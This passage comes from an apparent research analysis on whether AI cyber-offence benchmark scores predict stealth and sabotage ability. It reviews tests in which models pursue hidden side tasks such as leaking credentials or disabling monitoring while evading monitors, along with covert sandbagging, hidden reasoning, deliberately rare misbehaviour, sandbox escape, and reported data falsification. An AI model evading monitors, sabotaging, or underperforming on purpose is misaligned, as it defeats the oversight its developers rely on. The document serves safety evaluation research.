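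Mythos 5.2's 341 successes come to 39%, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives 42.4% for Astra. The two companies limit their models' effort in different ways, so the small gap doesn't show which model is better. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the original flaws let an attacker run code. If that share holds for the current version, the maximum score is 60–70%, and Mythos 5.2 has solved between 56% and 65% of what is possible. The test should still separate the next few models, but a score of 60% would probably be close to the maximum.

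The judge is a weak point. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags but received credit for only 157, so the judge rejected nearly a third. In Anthropic's September results, each model judged its own attempts. A difference between two models' scores could then partly reflect how strictly each marks its own work, and a model that wanted to underperform could also do so by marking itself down. Evaluators should record the raw flag count too, since it needs no judge. It may even predict stealth better, because it includes flags reached by routes that the test's designers did not intend, and finding such routes is one of the skills that hacking and scheming plausibly share.

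The Firefox 147 test, named after the browser version it uses, no longer separates the leading models. Anthropic gives the model 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each, with half credit for partial control. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of the 250 attempts. The test was also narrower than it looked, because for Mythos Preview it largely measured whether the model could exploit two bugs. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, cites Anthropic's system card for that model, which reports that its success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4% without the two most exploitable bugs.

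OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is much smaller, with 22 challenges, but it is unusually relevant because its targets resemble components of OpenAI's internal systems, such as the proxies that control outgoing network traffic. A misaligned model inside a company might have to get past this kind of software. OpenAI reports 10 successes for Astra and one for Sol. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result. The benchmark is private, so it is hard to use for comparing developers.

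### Cyber ranges

Two of the UK institute's ranges, *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower*, have published results. The institute counts the average number of attack steps a model completes, so a range gives partial credit, as ExploitBench does. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network without human help. Epoch AI notes that it also completed *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

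Once models regularly finish a cyber range, counting the steps they complete no longer separates them, and evaluators need a longer or better-defended network. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete attacks across ten scenarios, currently leaves more room for scores to rise. Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%, while Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mythos 5.2 made substantial progress on the benchmark without saturating it, according to thezvi.

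Irregular also confirmed to Epoch AI that CyScenarioBench scores from different developers are comparable, which is rare among cyber tests. This comparability may matter more than the small number of scenarios, because a study of stealth needs models from several companies.

### Why a "cyber score" has to name its sub-skill

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, since renamed the Binary Exploitation Benchmark, measures discovery and exploitation in the same runs. It uses roughly 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. At each one the model has to find a flaw without any hints and then develop it as far as it can. A crash earns 0.2, and the grade rises in steps of 0.2 to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Any score above zero means that the model found a flaw. Anthropic published these results for three models:

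| Model | Found a flaw | Reached the top exploitation grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 times |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 times |

The discovery rates are statistically indistinguishable. With 830 trials per model, the difference between any two rates has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the largest difference is 1.3 points. The difference in exploitation results between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 4 to 17 would occur less than 1% of the time. The gap between 13 and 17 could easily be due to chance.

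An evaluator testing whether cyber ability forecasts these models' stealth rates would make different predictions from two "cyber scores" on the same test. They would predict no difference between the three models if they used the discovery rate, but would predict that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 if they used the top grade.

These results don't show that discovery and exploitation are separate abilities. Anthropic runs the test on fully patched software, and some of the entry points may contain no flaw to find. If the practical ceiling is about 80%, the three models could differ in discovery and still score about the same. Mythos 5.2's lead on CVE Rediscovery and its results at Mozilla suggest that discovery is still improving. The top grade, by contrast, may be too hard to separate the models, since even the best one reached it at only about 2% of entry points.

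Other evidence suggests that vulnerability discovery matured earlier than exploit development. Epoch AI cites a startup's claim that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. By contrast, the model's advance in exploit development put it about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's combined cyber index, which consists mostly of exploit tests.

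As of December 2026, a reasonable choice would be CVE Rediscovery for discovery, ExploitGym for exploitation and CyScenarioBench for multi-step attacks, plus a fresh set of ExploitBench flaws if a developer is willing to run one. The evaluator should enter them as separate predictors and state each one's scoring rule and number of attempts. Averaging them would bring back the problem in the OSS-Fuzz results, because two models could have the same average even if one was much better at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them.

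## Choosing stealth and sabotage measures

A study of early warning also needs a stealth or sabotage score for the cyber results to predict. Developers publish several such scores, which can rank the same models differently.

### An ordinary job with a hidden task

SHADE-Arena is the 24-task stealth test in Anthropic's reports. A monitor reasons through the record of the whole attempt and gives it a suspicion score. Anthropic counts an attempt as a success if the model completes the harmful side task and the suspicion score stays below a threshold. The average weights all tasks equally.

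Anthropic's test in realistic software environments is a subset of LinuxArena, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research co-developed. The model has an engineering or administration job to do on a real Linux machine, along with a side task such as leaking a credential or weakening a firewall. Success means the same as in SHADE-Arena. Anthropic uses LinuxArena because it is closer to its actual deployments. LinuxArena is also more technical, so hacking knowledge may help directly with the side task.

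OpenAI has a similar test, OAI-repo Sabotage v2, set in a reconstruction of its own systems. The side task might be to disable monitoring or transfer protected model weights, and a program inspects the systems to check whether the sabotage worked. In one version the model gets step-by-step instructions for the side task, and in the other it gets only the objective. The instructions remove much of the technical difficulty, so if cyber scores predict success only in the version without them, the link probably comes from technical skill rather than concealment.

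OpenAI's Sneaky Sandbox Escape would be a poor outcome measure for this kind of study. It combines 40 coding tasks with 10 deliberately vulnerable sandboxes, and the model has to break out of a sandbox and disable a monitoring process. Because breaking out is a hacking task, cyber scores would correlate with the results even if hacking and stealth were otherwise unrelated.

### Completing the task and going unnoticed

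Because a stealth rate depends on both completing the side task and escaping the flag, very different models can have the same rate, as in this invented example:

| | Completes the side task | Completions not flagged | Stealth rate | Completed but flagged, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30 |
| Model B | 25% | 80% | 20% | 5 |

Model A is better at completing side tasks, but Model B is much better at hiding them. If both completed every side task and hid them no better than before, A's stealth rate would rise to 40% and B's to 80%. An evaluator who has only the stealth rate can't tell which of these two abilities a cyber score predicts.

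A rate that combines completing a side task with avoiding detection can miss large differences between models. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to solve a hard maths problem secretly while doing software work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could normally solve. GPT-6 Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did caught it every time. Neither model could complete the side tasks undetected, so their stealth rates would be the same, even though Astra was much better at doing two jobs at once.

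Developers rarely publish both parts. Anthropic gives a rough completion rate for Mythos 5.1's stealthiest configuration on LinuxArena, but only the combined rate for SHADE-Arena. In another test, OpenAI instructs Astra to attack a decoy system and reports the second part directly, as the share of successful attacks that a monitor catches. A monitor with full access caught all of them.

The unflagged share can also mislead because it covers only the tasks a model completed. Suppose a monitor misses 60% of completions on 12 easy side tasks and 20% on 12 hard ones, whichever model is acting. A weak model that always completes the easy tasks and never the hard ones has an unflagged share of 60%, while a strong model that always completes all 24 has a share of 40%. The strong model looks worse at hiding, even though the two hide equally well on any given task. Comparing models only on tasks that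 both can complete would fix this, but it requires results for each task.

It would also help to know how often the monitor flags *failed* attempts. Failed attempts don't affect the stealth rate, but they can expose a real schemer just as successful ones can.

### A stealth rate belongs to a model and a monitor

Mythos 5.1's rate on the same SHADE-Arena tasks was about 50% higher when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning. Anthropic treats the higher figure as an upper bound because its monitors can read the reasoning in deployment.

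OpenAI varies the monitor more systematically, comparing monitors given only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. On the repository sabotage test, Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading the reasoning-only monitor. The evasion rate was close to zero against a sensitive monitor with access to everything. Yet Astra sometimes avoided the top alert level in OpenAI's production monitoring system, which pages the security team. These are all legitimate measures of stealth. The production system is the most realistic, but OpenAI will keep changing it, so it is a bad way to compare models over time.

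The choice of monitor can determine whether two models appear to differ in stealth. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to avoid detection while doing so. A reasoning-only monitor caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly 100% of Sol's, which would make Astra look far better at covert sandbagging. But the first layer of the production monitoring system caught almost none from either model, so an evaluator using only that layer would find no difference.

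A stealth rate is also hard to interpret without the monitor's false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything would give every model a stealth rate of zero. OpenAI designed its sensitive monitor with little concern for false alarms, so monitors in everyday use may not achieve the same near-zero evasion rate.

In its standard monitoring tests, which include SHADE-Arena, OpenAI accounts for false alarms with a score that combines the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches with the share of innocent runs it correctly clears. OpenAI's SHADE-Arena scores are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's score measures the monitor's performance, so it can improve without any change in how well the model hides. For example, on a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra appeared easier to monitor than Sol from its actions alone, mainly because the monitor had raised more false alarms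 about Sol.

### Tests of single skills

Some tests measure one skill that a covert model would need, with no harmful task and often no monitor.

**Controlling written reasoning.** Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions of a test called CoT-Control, named after "chain of thought", another term for written reasoning. The model answers an exam question while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of responses in which it follows the instruction. The best models no longer struggle to do this. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models did, even when they knew that a monitor was reading. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

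OpenAI compares models at equal reasoning lengths because long reasoning is harder to control. The UK AI Security Institute also tested this skill, and Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. Astra is well ahead in both sets of results, but Sol's score from the Institute is three times its score from OpenAI, so figures from different testers shouldn't go into the same dataset without adjustment.

CoT-Control is useful for a forecasting study because it contains over 13,000 tasks and can separate models that would all score near zero on a full stealth test. But a model could do well simply because it is good at following instructions.

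**Doing without written reasoning.** A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. The UK institute therefore tested how well models solve competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary text.

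**Acting at a deliberately low rate.** A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 runs would have a 67% chance of getting through 4,000 test runs without misbehaving (0.9999^4000), but could still misbehave many times in a large deployment. Anthropic tests whether a model can act at a chosen low rate by asking it to take a particular harmless action 1% of the time, then sampling 4,000 responses in each of five settings. A model succeeds if it takes the action about 40 times in a setting. In the three settings where the model had to find its own way to randomise, no model tested ever took the action, so their true rates there are below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. Because all the models scored zero in these settings, there are no differences between them for cyber scores to predict.

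In the two settings where the prompt helped with randomising, Mythos 5.1 took the action, but less than 1% of the time. Anthropic notes that this isn't reassuring in itself, because rarer misbehaviour is harder to catch. An evaluator would have to decide in advance whether undershooting the target makes a score worse or more worrying.

### Google's stealth and situational-awareness challenges

Google's tests come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025). Five measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven measure situational awareness, the ability to reason about oneself and one's environment. Phuong and colleagues argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. This is a scheming inability argument, like those Balesni and colleagues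 describe.

In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one awareness challenge, the model has to notice that its own settings limit how much it can write, and change them. The suite covers planning around oversight more broadly than SHADE-Arena but has far fewer stealth tasks.

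Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for four of the stealth challenges and all eleven awareness challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved one stealth challenge and three awareness challenges, and Google concluded that it lacked the abilities needed to undermine human control. These results are from November 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The number solved is also a very coarse measure, because solving one more stealth challenge would raise the score from 25% to 50%. Google also publishes a graded score for each challenge, which would be better for a correlation study.

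Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now combines stealth and situational awareness in a single threshold. A model reaches it if Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, these abilities would let the model significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable. A yes-or-no threshold is of little use for measuring a correlation, but it could serve as the event that cyber scores are supposed to give early warning of.

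### Where the measures disagree

Anthropic's September results for Mythos 5.1 show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | What counts as success | Mythos 5.1 compared with other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| LinuxArena subset | Side task completed, suspicion below the threshold | Highest: about 22% without extended reasoning, 13% with it |
| SHADE-Arena, reasoning visible | Same | Level with Mythos Preview at 16–17% |
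| SHADE-Arena, reasoning hidden | Same, but the monitor can't read the reasoning | Slightly below Mythos Preview at about 25% |
| Control of written reasoning | Follows the instruction about its reasoning | Better than all earlier models except Mythos Preview |
| Acting 1% of the time | Observed rate close to 1% | No better than earlier models; Opus 5 came closest |

Some of this may be noise. The SHADE-Arena comparison uses only 24 tasks, so Mythos 5.1 could be somewhat stealthier than Mythos Preview despite its slightly worse result. The results also depend on Anthropic's search for effective prompts, which helped Mythos 5.1 the most on LinuxArena.

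Noise explains Claude Sonnet 5's results less convincingly. Sonnet 5's stealth rate on LinuxArena stayed near zero with every prompt Anthropic tried, but the model came close to the 1% target in one of the settings where Mythos 5.1 fell short. Anthropic traced Mythos 5.1's shortfall to a lack of variety in the random text it generated, which probably has little to do with its ability to hide a harmful task.

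OpenAI's results conflict in a similar way. Astra controls its written reasoning far better than Sol does, but on one SHADE-Arena side task that both models completed, OpenAI found Astra easier to catch because its attempts to hide its actions were more conspicuous. Controlling written reasoning and making actions look innocent may well be separate skills. If so, cyber scores could predict one and not the other.

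Gemini 3 Pro's results depended on who did the testing. It performed about as well as earlier Gemini models on most of Google's stealth challenges and much worse on one. External testers found it better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

### Which measure to use as the outcome

Some sabotage tests don't belong in the comparison because they measure propensity rather than ability. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, test whether a model working as a research assistant in a simulated AI company sabotages safety research of its own accord. The UK institute found no sabotage by Astra in its unprompted tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did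 so in 36 of 100. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so an evaluator who used Apollo's results as the sabotage score would conclude that hacking skill predicts less sabotage.

Among the capability tests, LinuxArena is probably the best main outcome for now. It is realistic, its rates are well above zero for the strongest models, and Anthropic has published at least part of the split between completion and concealment. The evaluator should try to predict completion and the unflagged share separately, and use the unflagged share as the main test of whether hacking skill predicts concealment. SHADE-Arena can be a check. For comparisons between companies, CoT-Control at a fixed reasoning length is the most promising, because the score doesn't depend on a monitor. The evaluator should commit to these choices before looking at the cyber scores. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure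 fits those scores, and so report either that Mythos 5.1 is stealthier than Mythos Preview or that it isn't.

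## Reading detection results inside cyber tests

The unflagged share measures concealment, and most published cyber scores include no comparable measure. But a few offensive security tests record whether the target's defences noticed the attack. This detection subscore is probably the closest link between hacking tests and stealth tests, because both require the model to complete a task without setting off a detector.

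### Ranges with nobody watching

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that AISI's test ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts, so an easily detected attack earned the same score as a silent one.

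The lack of a penalty for getting caught also affects how much a larger computing budget helps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers *The Last Ones* and an industrial range, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Some of that gain presumably comes from trying more things, and on a monitored network each extra try risks detection. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of working and a separate 2% chance of raising an alert. With 100 tries and no defenders, the model succeeds 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). If the first alert ends the attack, it succeeds at most about half the time, however many tries it is allowed.

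AISI had known about the gap for a while. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), one of the institute's range designers, said the first thing he would want to check was probably whether a model can avoid getting caught by a monitoring system. He also explained why so few tests check this. A CTF usually runs on a handful of software containers that can all connect to each other, with no security software. Realistic monitoring requires full virtual machines running several operating systems, with firewalls between them and defensive tools configured as they would be at a company. The people who can build this are mostly busy defending real networks. Existing ranges are often made for training people and tend to exercise one vulnerability at a time.

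### Zero Energy is hardened but barely watched

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes AISI's newest range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than *The Last Ones* and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

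A model succeeded if it recovered the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of one administrator account. The network ran automated endpoint protection (security software on individual machines). But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it had no security operations centre, and no human or AI responded to incidents. Help Net Security's summary of AISI's technical report gives solve rates, running times and costs but no count of alerts, so the result appears to measure only completion. The endpoint protection may have blocked some actions and forced the models to find others, but an alert alone would not have hindered them because nobody was there to respond to it.

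Zero Energy is therefore a much better test of breaking in than its predecessor, but only a slightly better test of staying hidden. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre makes the same distinction, saying the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they could skip the break-in from outside, one of the stages where a defender might have noticed them.

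AISI says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any detection. Those are different abilities, and a poorly designed subscore would mix them up. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. Suppose, for illustration, that both models set off alerts at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance of finishing a median-length run with no alert is e^(−15.4/20), or 46%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and e^(−42.6/20), or 12%, for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model would look nearly four times as stealthy only because it was faster.

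### Tests that include a detector

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) includes an early example. One scenario in OpenAI's cyber range requires the model to avoid endpoint detection. The defences detected GPT-5.3-Codex, but it still finished the scenario by a route that OpenAI had not intended. Whether that run counts as a success depends on whether the score measures completion or concealment. A model that can recover after detection may well be the more dangerous intruder, but the recovery wouldn't help it on SHADE-Arena or LinuxArena, where an attempt fails if a monitor flags it as suspicious.

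Irregular has the longest-running subscore, which is for the evasion part of its suite of isolated challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes this part as covering "avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools". Astra and Sol scored the same on it. Astra solved 20 of the suite's 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two domains, so the two challenges it never solved must be evasion challenges.

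The flat result is weak evidence, because an even split of the challenges over three domains would leave only about seven for evasion. If each counts as one trial, a 50% score has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, so a real improvement could easily fail to show up in the scores. Adding earlier models to the series is also hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, an older model, solved every challenge in the suite. Either Irregular has since changed the suite, so the results aren't comparable, or a model that is worse at hacking did better at evasion, perhaps by luck.

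Some cyber tests collect detection data but don't report it. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen ran 18 American and Chinese models against a live, defended network and scored how far each got through the stages of an intrusion. It confirmed each stage using network traffic, security logs, intrusion-detection sensors and the attacking model's transcript. Sensor alerts therefore helped confirm a model's progress, but triggering them did not lower its score. If Booz Allen kept the logs, it could work out when each model first triggered an alert. That would provide detection results for 18 models under identical conditions, far more models than any published stealth test has covered.

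*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that current systems can get past some of the defences on individual machines but "leave warning signals under defensive pressure". Getting past a block is evidently a separate skill from leaving no trace. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets AI defenders against an AI attacker and compares the attacker's success with and without them on the same network, so being noticed can reduce the attacker's success. However, a defender can also reduce it by closing off routes that the attacker needed, whether or not the defender has noticed anything, so the fall in success isn't a pure measure of stealth.

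### What a usable subscore needs

A detection subscore is hard to interpret without details of the detector, so the evaluator should report the product or model, its settings, and what activity it can monitor. The product's name alone is not enough. On Zero Energy, for example, AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly with the simulation. The false-alarm rate matters as much here as it does for an AI monitor. Akamai's *什么是端点检测和响应 (EDR)？*, a security company's explainer on endpoint detection, warns that these tools can produce many false alarms about legitimate administrative work. Measuring that rate requires ordinary activity on the network, and Zero Energy had no real users.

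The test also has to penalize the model for being detected, and make that clear to the model beforehand. The evaluator might end the run at the first serious alert, or let a defender lock the intruder out. Without a penalty, a noisy run may show only that the model had no reason to be quiet. Refusals should be recorded separately from failed attempts to hide. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that called for stealth, while a version tuned for cyber work carried out the same task. Counting that refusal as a failure would make the general model look bad at stealth when it had not attempted the task.

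Cyber tests, like stealth tests, need to report completion separately from detection, but even two figures can mislead when some models get further than others. If every stage of an attack carries a 10% risk of detection for every model, a model that gives up after three stages goes unnoticed in 73% of runs, and one that completes nine goes unnoticed in only 39%. Comparing models only over the stages that all of them reached keeps a weaker attacker from looking stealthier because it did less. *The Last Ones* would suit this well, since its 32 steps fall into 9 milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). An evaluator could add a detector and record at each milestone whether it had fired.

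None of the main published results meets all three requirements:

| Test | Detector | Cost of being noticed | What the result reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Ones* | None | None | Steps completed |
| Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection | No incident response | Completion, time and expense |
| Irregular's evasion challenges | Described only as existing security and monitoring tools | Not stated | One success rate |
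| Booz Allen's index | Intrusion sensors and logs | None in the score | Stages reached |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | AI defenders | Defenders can act against the attacker | Success with and without defenders |

Irregular's evasion score is the best available predictor of the unflagged share, mainly because it exists for several models. Evaluators should enter it separately from Irregular's other scores and treat a null result as uninformative until the suite has more evasion tasks.

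### Why a network defence is not an AI monitor

Even a well-made subscore would measure how well a model hides from network defences, which work differently from an AI monitor. Network defences look largely for known attack patterns. The contrast is not absolute, because Akamai points out that endpoint detection also analyses behaviour and can flag a legitimate tool that starts doing something abnormal. But such software works from running programs, network connections and file changes, and has no access to the model's written reasoning. A model could leave almost nothing for it to find while explaining the whole attack in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch it at once.

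A monitor of an AI agent also has to judge intent, by asking whether each action makes sense as part of the model's ordinary job. In a cyber range, the attack is the model's job, so the model doesn't need an innocent explanation for its actions and gets no practice at giving one. Running an AI monitor over the transcripts wouldn't fix this, because the evaluators openly assigned the attack.

More general skills could carry over, namely working out what gets recorded, doing no more than the task requires, and giving up an approach that is likely to attract attention. Because these skills mostly concern actions, detection subscores should predict the unflagged share best when the monitor is shown only actions and worst when it is shown only reasoning.

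The one pair of models with suitable results fits this prediction loosely. Irregular's evasion score barely differed between Sol and Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did much better than Sol against a reasoning-only monitor but was easier to catch on one SHADE-Arena task. The evasion score would have been a fair guide to the SHADE-Arena result but would have missed Astra's improvement against the reasoning-only monitor.

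## Making the scores comparable and checking that the model tried

A cyber score and a stealth rate both depend on effort as well as ability. The evaluators have to find good prompts and allow enough computing time, and the model has to try. Differences in effort between models can create or hide a correlation between the two scores.

If effort is unrelated to ability, its effect on the correlation can be written as:

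> observed correlation = r × √((1 − u)(1 − v)) + k × √(u × v)

Here *r* is the true correlation between cyber ability and stealth, *u* and *v* are the shares of the variation in cyber and stealth scores that come from effort, and *k* is the correlation between the effort spent on the two tests. Suppose effort accounts for 30% of the variation in cyber scores and 60% of the variation in stealth scores. If cyber ability and stealth were unrelated but testers always raised their effort on both tests together, the observed correlation would be 0.42. It would also be 0.42 if the true correlation were 0.8 and effort on one test were unrelated to effort on the other. If testers put more effort into the cyber test for some models and into the stealth test for others, the observed correlation could be near zero even with a true correlation of 0.8. An evaluator therefore can't interpret an observed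 correlation without knowing how much effort went into each score.

### Cyber scores rise with the computing budget

Evaluators limit how long a model can work on a challenge. Until late 2025 the limit made little difference, because most models stopped making progress early. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. AISI and Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on a subset of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

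In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, which gives about 5.4 points per doubling, so the same model would score about 17.5% at 10 million. Two equally capable models could then appear more than 12 points apart because one tester allowed 10 million tokens and another allowed 50 million.

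Giving every model the same token budget removes this problem, but the size of the budget still matters. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a tight limit shrinks the gap between their scores. If the newer models are also stealthier, a tight limit could hide part of the link between cyber scores and stealth.

Reporting the score at several budgets is better than reporting it at one. This doesn't require extra runs, because one long run also gives the results at every smaller budget if the evaluator records when each success came. The evaluator can then compare a new model with an older one that was tested with only 10 million tokens. Time limits make scores harder to compare than token limits do, because they favour models that run faster. Anthropic, for example, gives its models two or six hours on ExploitGym.

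A single attempt is affordable even with a large token budget. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular proposes tracking the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It starts high because few attempts succeed on a small budget, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already failed. When testing one model, the budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop. That budget differs between models, so a comparison should give every model the same budget, at least as large as the highest of these.

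AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity. Some of METR's results suggest that it doesn't hold for all software engineering tasks. If it doesn't, raising budgets on every test would lift cyber scores more than general ones, and models would seem to have become specialised in hacking when only the testing had changed.

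### Models that stop early

A model may also stop before its budget runs out. Anthropic tested the effect of this in 410 runs of Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench. In half of the runs, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other half, the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early without having run its own code. Anthropic reports that the model demonstrated an average of 11.80 out of 16 capabilities without these prompts and 12.61 with them.

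That gain is about 5% of the maximum score, and the published scores of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on the same benchmark were only nine points apart. Urging one model to continue but not the other could therefore produce a gap about half as large as the one between these two generations, although the published scores may average attempts differently.

Running both versions of the test on every model would show which ones tend to stop early. A large gain from urging means that the ordinary score understates what the model can do, but doesn't show why the model stopped. It may have misjudged its chances, or it may not have been trying to succeed.

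More effort can lower a model's stealth rate. In Anthropic's April tests on SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 had a stealth rate of 0–3% with extended reasoning, and the rate fell to zero at maximum effort because longer reasoning gave the monitor more evidence. Mythos 5.1's rate barely changed with effort. An evaluator who set every model to maximum effort on both tests would therefore raise cyber scores while lowering some models' stealth rates. Trying several settings and using each model's best one would be fairer.

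### A search for better prompts more than tripled a stealth rate

In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had a stealth rate of roughly 4–5% on SHADE-Arena with extended reasoning, slightly above the 3.8% in its separate risk update. It concluded that prompting could not raise the rate much further. Prompts that reduced refusals did not raise it, and a version of the model without harmlessness training did slightly worse. Anthropic said that a substantially higher rate, if the model was capable of one, would require fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), which it had not attempted.

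This conclusion was wrong. In September Anthropic ran an automated search for better prompts and tested every model with every prompt. This raised Mythos Preview's measured rate to about the same level as Mythos 5.1's, at 16–17%. Mythos Preview's rate had more than tripled, although the model was the same and the new tests used a stronger monitor, which on its own should have lowered the rate.

On this test, all of the apparent growth in stealth from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 came from changes in the testing. The headline figures in the two system cards are 4–5% for Mythos Preview and 16–17% for Mythos 5.1. Comparing them directly would make stealth seem to have more than tripled in five months, while the models' hacking scores were also rising. That would look like good evidence that stealth and hacking ability go together.

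Better prompts help some models much more than others, as they did on LinuxArena, so multiplying the old scores by three would not correct them. If evaluators search for better prompts using mainly the newest model, the prompts they find will probably suit that model best and exaggerate its lead.

Prompts may not carry over between tests either. In April Anthropic used SHADE-Arena to refine prompts that told Mythos Preview to attempt the hidden task only when it was confident of success. These prompts raised the share of its attempts that succeeded unnoticed on SHADE-Arena but lowered that share on an early version of the Linux test. The evaluator therefore needs to search for prompts separately for each test, and to search the same amount for each model.

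A wide search can also inflate a score. Anthropic reports each model's highest-scoring run in each condition, and the highest of several noisy results is usually partly luck. If ten prompts all have a true stealth rate of 10% and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the ten measurements will average about 14.6%. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt using one set of attempts and reporting its score on a fresh set.

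### Repairing a series after the monitor changes

Anthropic changed its SHADE-Arena monitor twice in 2026, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6 and then to Opus 4.8, so scores from before and after each change can't be compared directly. If one model has a 10% stealth rate against the old monitor and its successor has the same rate against a better one, the successor is probably stealthier, but the scores don't show by how much.

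Testing the older model against the new monitor solves this, because the two models then face the same opponent. Anthropic did so in September for all the models it compared. It also ran the reverse test on LinuxArena, using the improved prompts with Mythos Preview against the monitor that had been in use in April. The results show how much depends on the comparison:

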